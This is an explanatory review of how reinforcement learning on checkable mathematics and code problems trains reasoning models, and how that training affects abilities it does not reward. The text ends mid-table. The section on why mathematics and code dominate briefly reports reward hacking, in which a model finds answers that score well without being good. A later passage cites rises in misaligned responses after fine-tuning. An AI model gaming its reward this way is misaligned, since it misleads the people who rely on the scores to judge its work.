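# Uneven Capability Profiles in Reasoning Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning, and What They Mean for Evaluation

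## How reasoning models are trained, and why their abilities may be uneven

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. Developers make one by having a language model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and rewarding correct attempts. A well-documented early example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Training of this kind greatly improves performance on the kinds of problem it rewards. Its effect on other abilities, such as following a story or working out what another person believes, is much less clear, because the reward does not depend on them.

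### From predicting text to writing out the working

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but may well follow a user's question with more questions.

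The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect questions with good answers, written by people or a stronger model, and train the base model to reproduce those answers token by token. The quality of the examples limits what SFT can achieve. Guo and colleagues argue that human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to learn.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For several years the score usually came from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a version that replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. In the simplest case, the program returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In a review of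 2025 excerpted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training.

### One training step

Most RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. The previous standard algorithm, PPO, needed an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as that estimate.

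For example, a model might be asked "How many positive whole numbers divide 36 exactly?", to which the correct answer is 9. The model writes four solutions, which differ because the sampling is partly random, and their final answers are 9, 8, 6 and 10. The checker gives the first a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the group's average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each solution then receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.

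| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the tokens of the first solution more likely and those of the other three less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the change small, the method caps the benefit of shifting probabilities far in a single update and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

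If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time. A correct solution also gets a larger advantage when correct solutions are rarer. If three of the four were correct, each of those would get only +0.58. The advantage applies to the whole solution, so a muddled step in a solution that reaches 9 is reinforced as much as a sound one.

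DeepSeek first ran this procedure on a base model with no SFT. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 solutions per question. Besides correctness, the reward covered only format, chiefly whether the model put its working between the designated markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its working, produced text that was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

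To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It used SFT on a few thousand readable, conversational examples, then RLVR, then SFT on much broader material, and finally a second round of reinforcement learning. A little SFT at the start seems to help even when its content is poor. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a model first trained on eight corrupted examples, which supplied only the form of an answer, was more accurate after GRPO than one trained with GRPO alone. Accuracy after SFT did not correlate significantly with final accuracy. The paper's interpretation is that SFT establishes the form of reasoning and reinforcement learning then finds the part that works.

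### Why mathematics and code dominate

GRPO needs a score for every sampled answer, and the DeepSeek run above sampled 512 answers per step. A program can score them automatically in mathematics by comparing the final number with a stored one, and in code by running the submission against a set of tests. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that mathematics became the stand-in for reasoning in general because its problems are well posed and its answers unambiguous. Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2025) quoted, made the broader point that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

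Three abilities that matter for the rest of the subject fit this scheme less well, and a sample question shows what each involves.

- **Theory of mind** is the ability to infer what others believe, want, feel or intend. *Maya leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out. Tom moves them to a coat pocket. Where will Maya look first?*
- **Narrative comprehension** means tracking events, causes, characters and their states through a story. *The ferryman sold his boat in chapter two. Why does he need to borrow one in chapter nine?*
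- **Literary interpretation** means explaining what a text means through its style, voice, ambiguity and context. *The narrator tells us six times that she bears her sister no grudge. How does the repetition affect our trust in her?*

The question about Maya has one right answer, the drawer, so a program could mark it. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) describes training that works this way, using GRPO and an automatic reward for the answer. Most judgements about other people are less clear-cut. If the question were why Tom moved the keys, several motives might fit, and a good answer would weigh them. The question about the narrator is even harder to mark. Two critics can give different answers that are both worth reading, and a third can reach a reasonable conclusion for bad reasons.

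Developers can use a reward model for such questions instead, as DeepSeek did for general helpfulness. But a reward model only approximates good judgement, and with enough training a language model finds answers that score well without being good. Guo and colleagues encountered this problem, known as reward hacking, and named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is difficult to build. They used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning. Checkable problems therefore differ in the amount of training they allow as well as the kind of reward they use, since they can support thousands of steps before the reward becomes unreliable.

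Besides ease of checking, laboratories choose what to train on partly by the revenue it might bring, according to a 2026 comment by Karpathy that traeai reposted. Laboratories also choose what to measure. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks (standard tests) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. After 2023, the three companies adopted many new tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but no new tests of reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning. This is partly because models had already reached high scores on most of the older reading tests. Even so, a modest decline in how well a new model reads stories could easily go unnoticed at its launch.

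### "Jagged" ability

Uneven abilities are usually called "jagged". The term goes back to a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, which described a "jagged technological frontier" with some tasks inside AI's reach and others, seemingly no harder, outside it. They ran an experiment with 758 management consultants, summarised in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). On a product-innovation task, consultants with access to GPT-4 worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case whose solution depended on clues in interview notes, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short introduction to prompting. Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024, noting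 that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems but get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy said he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reconstructs the exchange and concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's phrase.

Jaggedness depends on what a model is compared with. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compare models with people, whose abilities are also uneven, so a model that is equally far below the human average at everything counts as smooth. They propose an index of jaggedness and suggest, without testing the idea, that RLVR or SFT may increase it by pushing a model towards specific goals. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning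 with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) offers some support for this hypothesis. It lists side effects that have accompanied gains from RLVR, including models declining to answer less often when they should, expressing confidence that does not match their accuracy, and following instructions less faithfully. But *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that the cause of an uneven profile in a large model is difficult to find, because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out.

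The strongest models of late 2026 are still uneven, though their weakest abilities have improved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. Models of the same generation have produced a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to get all four right on four attempts each, the average for the best five fell to 85.8%.

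Individual human testers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the leading models' single-try score, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least one model from earlier in the year had got wrong. The models' main remaining weakness is visual perception, which was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. Additional reasoning helped far less there than on text. The exam is of little use for assessing language, because only three of its 136 groups of questions deal with implied meaning or sarcasm, and it has no category for stories or literature.

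### Three ways to look for a side effect

Published studies use three kinds of comparison to test whether RLVR changes how a model interprets stories or people, and only one isolates the effect of that training.

One comparison tests a single checkpoint (a saved state of a model) before and after RLVR. Huan and colleagues provide the cleanest design. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems and other copies with SFT on worked solutions to the same problems. Since the base model and the problems were identical, differences in the results must come from the training method and the worked solutions used in SFT. DeepSeek's own results for R1 allow a rougher version of the before-and-after test. Between the checkpoints before and after the first round of RLVR, the AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests of general helpfulness, the ArenaHard score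 fell from 77.0 to 73.2, while the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 50.1 to 55.8. That round also included a small reward for keeping to one language, so correctness was not the only thing being rewarded.

Training can change how a model presents its answers as well as what it can do, so a difference between scores before and after training may not be entirely a difference in ability. The base model in Huan and colleagues' study scored 10 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. That is implausibly low for a model with 14 billion parameters, and the model probably often gave answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. If so, some of any later improvement would come from a change in format. This is less of a concern when the starting checkpoint already follows instructions.

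The second comparison uses a single finished model and switches its thinking mode on and off. The model writes out its working before answering when the mode is on, and answers immediately when it is off. In the Qwen3 family, the software turns thinking off by inserting an empty block where the working would go, and the model has learned to continue from there with a direct answer. Both conditions use the same parameters, so the comparison is a well-controlled test of written working but a poor test of RLVR. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers added the non-thinking mode through further SFT after reinforcement learning on reasoning, so any changes that learning made to the parameters are present in both modes.

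Other models are even less suited to the purpose. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from larger ones through SFT and distillation, in which a small model learns to match a large one. A.X K1 learned its thinking mode through SFT, and the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) states that its reinforcement learning used only instruction-following data, so turning thinking on and off in that model reveals nothing about RLVR on mathematics. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that models that learn both modes together may also write out their working when the user has asked for a direct answer, so researchers need to check the outputs.

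The third comparison is between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning relative, typically DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. It is the easiest to run, because both models are public, and it helps people choose between them, but it is weak evidence about RLVR. R1 and V3 share a base model, but V3 then went through its own SFT and reinforcement learning, while R1 went through a different sequence that included SFT on about 800,000 samples (a figure from the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Those samples included non-reasoning material that DeepSeek added partly to improve R1's writing. If R1 interprets a poem better than V3, that material may be the reason, and if it does worse, the later preference training could be the cause.

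The label "reasoning model" also covers models trained in different ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) contrasts QwQ-32B, which its developers trained directly with reinforcement learning, with families of distilled models that learned to reason from a stronger model's output. A study that pools both kinds and compares them with ordinary chat models mixes the effects of RLVR with those of imitation.

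## What training on mathematics does to abilities it does not reward

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually changes a model's scores on other language tasks very little. It sometimes raises or lowers them sharply, and many of the largest changes involve the form of the model's answers. Huan and colleagues concluded more optimistically in July 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains in mathematics over to other tasks, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost general abilities. The scores they report show a wide gap between the two methods, but the evidence for broad transfer is much weaker because most of it comes from a single test.

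### The audit and the transferability index

Huan and colleagues first audited more than 20 public reasoning models. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as coding, science and planning) and "non-reasoning". The last group contained four tests:

- CoQA asks a series of questions about a passage.
- MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts.
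- IFEval checks whether a model obeys precise instructions.
- HaluEval asks a model to tell factual content from invented content.

They defined a transferability index to compare models. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the original score, so a rise from 50 to 60 is a gain of 0.2. The index for a group of tests is the average relative gain on that group, divided by the average relative gain on mathematics and multiplied by 100. A positive index means the other abilities improved along with mathematics, and an index of 100 means they improved by the same proportion.

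On the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models in the published comparison had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index. But the models came from different developers, who used different data and different starting models. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, whereas all six reinforcement-learning models began as base models. An instruction-tuned model has more ability to lose. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scores 80.0 on IFEval when instruction-tuned and 47.4 as a base model.

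The index can also mislead when starting scores are very low. Its highest value, 104.5, belongs to a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and whose HaluEval score rose from 1.1 to 2.1. The model's other two scores fell slightly. The index counts the one-point rise on CoQA as a gain of more than 300%.

The opposite happened with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the only model trained by reinforcement learning that had a negative index. Its scores fell sharply on IFEval (from 83.8 to 59.8) and HaluEval (from 52.1 to 25.5), but its index was only −6.8 because its gain in mathematics (from 10.7 to 57.0 on AIME 2024) made the divisor large.

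### The same problems, taught in two ways

The controlled study from the previous section avoids differences between developers by training every copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Huan and colleagues ran GRPO for 140 steps. For SFT, they used solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B and discarded those with wrong answers. The SFT column below shows results for the copy trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B generated in thinking mode.

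| Test | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Relative gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | +3.28 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | +3.09 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | +0.45 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | +0.21 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | +1.82 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | +0.09 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | +0.01 |
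| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | +0.14 |

The average relative gain from reinforcement learning is 1.76 on the four mathematics tests and 0.52 on the four non-reasoning tests. The second gain is about 29% of the first, which matches the published index of 29.3.

CoQA accounts for almost 90% of the non-reasoning gain. As the previous section explained, the base model's score of 10 on that test probably reflects answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. Without CoQA, the average gain on the other three tests is 0.08 and the index falls to about 5. In points, the model gained 6.3 on MC-TACO, 0.8 on IFEval and 5.0 on HaluEval. These results are good evidence that this training run did little harm, but they only weakly support the claim that learning mathematics made the model better at understanding language, especially since CoQA is the only one of the four that tests how well a model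 reads a passage.

The index for other reasoning tasks has the same weakness. It depends heavily on ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Recomputed from the published scores, the index is about 84 with ACPBench and about 15 without it.

### A near-repeat of the experiment

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO for 200 steps on the same base model as the earlier study, with almost the same training set. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Before GRPO training, the Qwen model scored 54.3 on ACPBench in their test, against 10.7 in the earlier study. The model was identical, so the difference must come from how the two teams ran the test.

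Their published scores allow the same calculation, with a test called OMEGA in place of OlympiadBench.

| Study | Starting model | Non-reasoning index with CoQA | Without CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 29 | 5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 125 | −1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B-IT | 100 | −53 |

The Gemma figures vary so widely partly because they are divided by the model's gain in mathematics, which was small. Its individual scores are easier to interpret. CoQA rose from 52.3 to 78.6, MC-TACO fell from 76.5 to 68.1, and IFEval and HaluEval each fell by about a point. A starting score of 52.3 on CoQA is believable, so the rise may reflect a real improvement in answering questions about a passage, although a shift towards shorter answers could also have raised the score.

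In the Qwen model, IFEval fell by 6.6 points and HaluEval by 6.7, whereas the earlier study had found small gains. Differences of this size may be due to chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) repeated one SFT run three times, changing only the random seed, and the average scores on their Greek reasoning tests were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimated that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per method. The number of runs needed will vary between models and tests, but comparing two single runs cannot show whether a difference of a few points is real.

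Other studies support the view that reinforcement learning on text seldom causes large losses. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that, after training on mathematics alone, skill profiles were smoother with reinforcement learning than with SFT, though gains outside mathematics were limited. In *CFA* (2026), which trained text models on several narrow tasks, the largest drop on any one test was 7.2% and the averages moved by less than a point. Averages can hide large losses, however. When the same paper applied this kind of training to models that also process images, some visual abilities fell by as much as 67.4%, but the overall average hardly changed because unrelated scores rose.

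### How much of the loss under SFT is forgetting?

Some scores in the SFT column of the first table are too low to be explained by "catastrophic forgetting", the term researchers use for a large loss of earlier abilities. HaluEval poses a choice between two answers, so a model that had forgotten everything relevant would still get about half right by guessing, as long as it gave its answers in the expected form. Huan and colleagues' SFT copy scored 2.3, and both of Cheng and colleagues' SFT models scored 0.0.

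Huan and colleagues provide more direct evidence in a baseline comparison of the released Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode on and off.

| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off | SFT copy from the controlled study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 2.6 | 44.1 | 1.7 |
| HaluEval | 5.5 | 70.7 | 2.3 |
| IFEval | 42.9 | 90.5 | 42.3 |

The first two columns describe the same parameters, so turning thinking on cannot have removed any of the model's knowledge. Its scores with thinking on are close to those of the SFT copy. This suggests that the copy did badly largely because it had learned to write long working before every answer, and these tests either penalised the working or failed to find the answer after it.

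In one of the study's examples of this habit, both copies of the model had to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. The SFT copy opened with "Okay, so I need to write an email" and then spent more than 3,000 tokens going over the instructions again and again. The copy trained by reinforcement learning repeated the request and wrote the email.

Tests that require no written answer give a better idea of what a model has lost. Cheng and colleagues scored HEAD-QA, a set of medical examination questions, by checking which of the listed options the model gave the highest probability. The Qwen model scored 36.1 before training, 36.4 after SFT and 37.0 after reinforcement learning, so neither method lowered its score. Gemma fell from 39.2 to 34.3 after SFT, but only to 38.7 after reinforcement learning. SFT therefore probably causes some real forgetting, and the amount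 depends on how well the teacher model suits the student model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma lost more because the worked solutions came from a Qwen model.

A large change in score on MC-TACO, which looks like another test of this kind, can mean that a model has switched from always answering yes to always answering no. In Huan and colleagues' results, two models score exactly 33.9 and two others exactly 66.1. The two scores add up to 100, as one would expect if each model gave the same answer to every question.

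### Does reinforcement learning disturb the model less?

Huan and colleagues attribute the gap between the methods to SFT changing much of the model's behaviour while reinforcement learning changes only a little of it. They support this explanation with three measurements.

The first is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The copy trained by reinforcement learning diverged from the base model by 0.084 on mathematics questions and 0.019 on IFEval. The copy trained to imitate solutions written without thinking mode diverged by 0.372 on mathematics and 0.283 on IFEval.

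For the second measurement, they looked up where each token written by a trained model ranked in the base model's list of likely next tokens. The average token had dropped 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and 10.6 places after SFT on the non-thinking solutions. In the resignation email, 14 tokens changed rank for the copy trained by reinforcement learning and 158 for the copy trained to imitate thinking mode.

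For the third measurement, the researchers reduced the model's internal activations to two main directions of variation and calculated how far the average position had moved.

| Training | Shift on mathematics | Shift on non-reasoning tests | Average non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT on thinking-mode solutions | 19.2 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT on non-thinking solutions | 21.4 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

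This last result fits the explanation badly, because the size of the internal shift does not predict how these models score on non-reasoning tests. On those tests, reinforcement learning and SFT on thinking-mode solutions produced nearly the same internal shift, but their average scores differed by 32 points. The copy trained on non-thinking solutions shifted three times as far as either, yet it scored higher than the SFT copy trained on thinking-mode solutions.

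*RL's Razor* (2025) supports a link between divergence and forgetting, but doesn't show that divergence is the whole cause. For both SFT and reinforcement learning, divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. The paper also worked out, for a simple image-labelling task, which correct set of labels would change the model least. SFT on those labels caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning did. Forgetting depended on the behaviour the model learned, and reinforcement learning happened to find behaviour close to the model's own.

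*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own text. When the researchers ran SFT on answers produced during reinforcement learning, forgetting decreased. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and some models with larger divergence forgot less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found a case where reinforcement learning changed the model's outputs more than SFT did but preserved more of its earlier performance and internal circuits.

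The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference mathematically. SFT minimises a divergence averaged over the example answers. If the examples contain something to which the model assigns low probability, the loss stays high until the model learns to produce it. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the reverse divergence, averaged over the model's own answers, so the model can meet the objective by favouring good answers that it already sometimes gives.

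The SFT and reinforcement learning runs in the controlled study also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Huan and colleagues used 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning, as did Cheng and colleagues. These settings are common for each method, but the fiftyfold difference could account for some of the difference in how much the two methods disturbed the model.

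### How small changes can still remove an ability

A model that stays close to its original behaviour can still lose something important. Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of how this happens, in which a model answers a question by choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and this preference spreads to other questions that the model represents in a similar way. In the theory's limiting case, the favoured strategies keep their original proportions relative to one another and all others disappear.

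Suppose that a model, when asked about a story, lists the events in order 50% of the time, looks for a key sentence 30% of the time and imagines a character's point of view 20% of the time. If training on mathematics favours the first two strategies and eliminates the third, their shares rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The model then gets better at questions that need a key sentence and can no longer answer those that need a character's point of view. The effect on a new task depends on which strategies the training happened to favour and which the task needs.

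The effect in real models is milder. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from six benchmarks, covering mathematics, code and other subjects, and had a language model classify the strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning on mathematics. About one answer in eight after training used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts, so the training also made some rare strategies more likely.

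Losses of this kind can occur within mathematics. Training raised the Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved 90.0% of the problems at least once before training and only 83.3% after. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) followed individual problems during training and found that models could no longer solve some that they had solved earlier, even as the overall score rose. Replay during training reduced these losses.

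### A multilingual model that began answering in English

Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, report one of the sharpest contrasts between rewarded and unrewarded abilities. They studied a 30-billion-parameter model that handles English and eight Indian languages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model reliably replied in the right script. They then trained it with GRPO on mathematics, structured data, office tools and multiple-choice questions, without rewarding it for using the right language.

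The model's score on MATH, a large set of competition problems, rose by 36.07 points. On XQuAD, a model answers questions by copying a phrase from a passage, and the F1 score measures how much its answer overlaps with the reference. The model's F1 score rose by 11.71 points on the English version but fell by 19.32 points, from 36.51 to 17.19, on the version in Indian languages.

The score may have fallen mostly because the model switched to answering in English. The share of answers written in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, and an English answer shares almost no words with a Tamil reference answer, so it scores close to zero even if it is right. Regrading that tolerated extra prose around an answer barely changed the result, as expected if the language was the problem. The model could still write Indian languages when the task explicitly required it, since its score for translating into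 them from English rose by 21.78 points. Answering in English is a real failure for someone who asked a question in Tamil, but it does not show that the model understood the passage less well.

Raj and colleagues suggest that the rewards indirectly favoured English because structured data and tool calls can earn full reward with English content. When answers to the same prompt differed in script, those in Latin script received 0.168 more reward on average, although the answers may have differed in other ways. Training with an accuracy reward does not always shift a model towards English. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos taught a model to reason in Greek before running RLVR, 98.2% of its working stayed in Greek.

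#### The gain in mathematics was mostly a matter of boxes

The gain on MATH needs the same scrutiny. On this test, a model should put its final answer in a box, which is standard mathematical formatting. The total score depends on the share of answers in a box (*b*), the accuracy of those answers (*a*) and the accuracy of the rest (*u*).

score = *b* × *a* + (1 − *b*) × *u*

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
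| Answers in a box (*b*) | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy of boxed answers (*a*) | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy of other answers (*u*) | 1.5% | 11.4% |

With all 5,000 problems pooled, the formula gives a score of about 51 before training and 86 after, a gain of 34.80 points. If accuracy among boxed answers had stayed at its original 91.1%, the rise in boxed answers alone would have added 33.13 points, or 95.2% of the gain. Greater accuracy among boxed answers adds only 1.39 points.

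This does not prove that the model could already solve the problems, because some of its unboxed answers may have been wrong or unfinished, and Raj and colleagues did not regrade them by content. But other scores suggest that answer format was a large part of the problem. Before this training, the model solved 72.9% of AIME 2025 but only 48.7% of MATH, which is generally easier. After training, its AIME score rose by only 1.5 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found that reinforcement learning improved answer format. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while it stayed flat in a control run with random rewards.

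#### What a second training run recovered and lost

Raj and colleagues trained another model from the same starting point, adding instruction-following tasks in Indian languages, a reward for answering in the right script, and a penalty for repetition.

| Test | First model | Sibling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD in Indian languages (exact match) | 12.86 | 32.00 | +19.14 |
| Hindi instruction following | 50.59 | 72.29 | +21.70 |
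| MATH | 84.76 | 86.76 | +2.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.38 | 65.42 | −8.96 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.27 | 48.21 | −13.06 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 77.26 | 63.34 | −13.92 |

Both models' averages over 33 measures round to 0.6612, so a single overall score would show no difference between them. The sibling still did worse on one set of translated instructions, where the share of its output in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6% even though its training rewarded using the right script. Several things changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which one restored the Indian-language scores or which one reduced the model's programming ability.

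Most of these comparisons rest on one run per model, and they are easy to get wrong. Raj and colleagues at first used the wrong SFT checkpoint as their baseline, which made the gain on AIME 2025 look like 40 points instead of 1.5.

### Training on code, puzzles and mixtures

Experiments with other subjects do not consistently show which subjects improve which others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9.07 to between 21 and 24, depending on the dataset, but reduced programming performance. By contrast, in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), training on either mathematics or code improved both. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics set, scores on programming contests improved further, but the IFEval score fell to 56.7, compared with 59.6 after training on mathematics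 alone.

Training on a mixture of subjects can reduce other abilities more than training on a single subject. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which training on mathematics alone lowered programming performance by 3.23%, while training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered it by 22.56%. Adding code to the mixture prevented this larger drop. The order of training also matters. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model that trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one that trained on science alone.

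*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) looked for a cause by comparing the directions in which training on different subjects moves a model's parameters. The updates for mathematics and code pointed away from those for almost every other subject, and most strongly away from each other. The proposed reason is that Qwen base models were already trained on so much mathematics and code that further training only refines a specialised skill. If so, the side effects of training on mathematics may depend on what a model learned in pretraining, which would help explain why Qwen and Gemma respond differently to training on the same problems.

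The design of the reward can matter as much as the subject. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the model's MATH-500 score from 0.13 to 0.55, but its score for recognising true statements fell from 0.27 to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised that second score to 0.66, although the training set contained no true statements. With the same starting checkpoint and data, two versions of the reward that differed in how they treated declining to answer produced results 33 points apart.

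Effects on safety behaviour are similarly inconsistent. After Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model on mathematics, its accuracy on a test of when to refuse requests fell from 74.0% to 66.3%. In *CFA*, a smaller model refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after similar training. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning raised the rate of misaligned responses by 5.27%. Fine-tuning on the same questions with a copying task instead of reasoning made almost no difference.

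### Everyday language

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model understands what a speaker means at successive stages of training, which none of the four non-reasoning tests examines. A listener who hears "some students passed" normally infers that not all of them did, though the sentence would still be literally true if they all had. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave the two readings, so neither the format of its answer nor any written working could affect the result.

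The base version of OLMo-3, an open model, chose the everyday reading of "some" in 75.6% of cases. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to that base model, barely changed the figure, to 78.2%, while SFT on written-out reasoning reduced it to 39.7%. Reinforcement learning did lower the figure in some other models. In the OLMo-3 version that had been through SFT and preference tuning, a final round of reinforcement learning lowered it from 53.8% to 32.1%. RLVR lowered it from 37.2% to 24.4% in the older OLMo-2-7B and had no effect in Tülu 3.

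A literal reading of "some" is a different interpretation and not strictly a mistake. A second test, which had right and wrong answers, measured whether models understood indirect replies, such as answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves". The OLMo-3 base model understood 67.0% of these. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left that almost unchanged, at 67.7%. SFT on reasoning raised it to 76.8%, even though it also made the model read "some" more literally.

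## Whether reasoning models are better at inferring beliefs and intentions

Reasoning models do better than comparable models on some tests of theory of mind and worse on others. In January, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning makes models more reliable when researchers reword a test. But in February, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found that reasoning models often did no better than non-reasoning models, and that longer reasoning could make them worse. Much of the second result may be due to a limit on how much the models could write. Several models current in late 2026 answer hard questions about nested beliefs far better with thinking mode on than off.

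### Three tests of theory of mind

Gong and colleagues used three benchmarks. The first, HiToM, tests beliefs about other people's beliefs. Wu, He and colleagues created it in *HI-TOM* (2023) with a script that fills story templates with random people, rooms, objects and containers. Each story comes with five questions of increasing depth (*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, 2025), and the model chooses from 15 possible locations.

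In one story, Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander are in a bathroom, where a green pepper is in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves, and Jacob leaves after her. Lily then moves it to a green pantry and leaves, followed by Lucas. Alexander puts it back in the suitcase and leaves. Questions of each order might be as follows.

| Order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
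| 0 | Where is the pepper really? | Suitcase |
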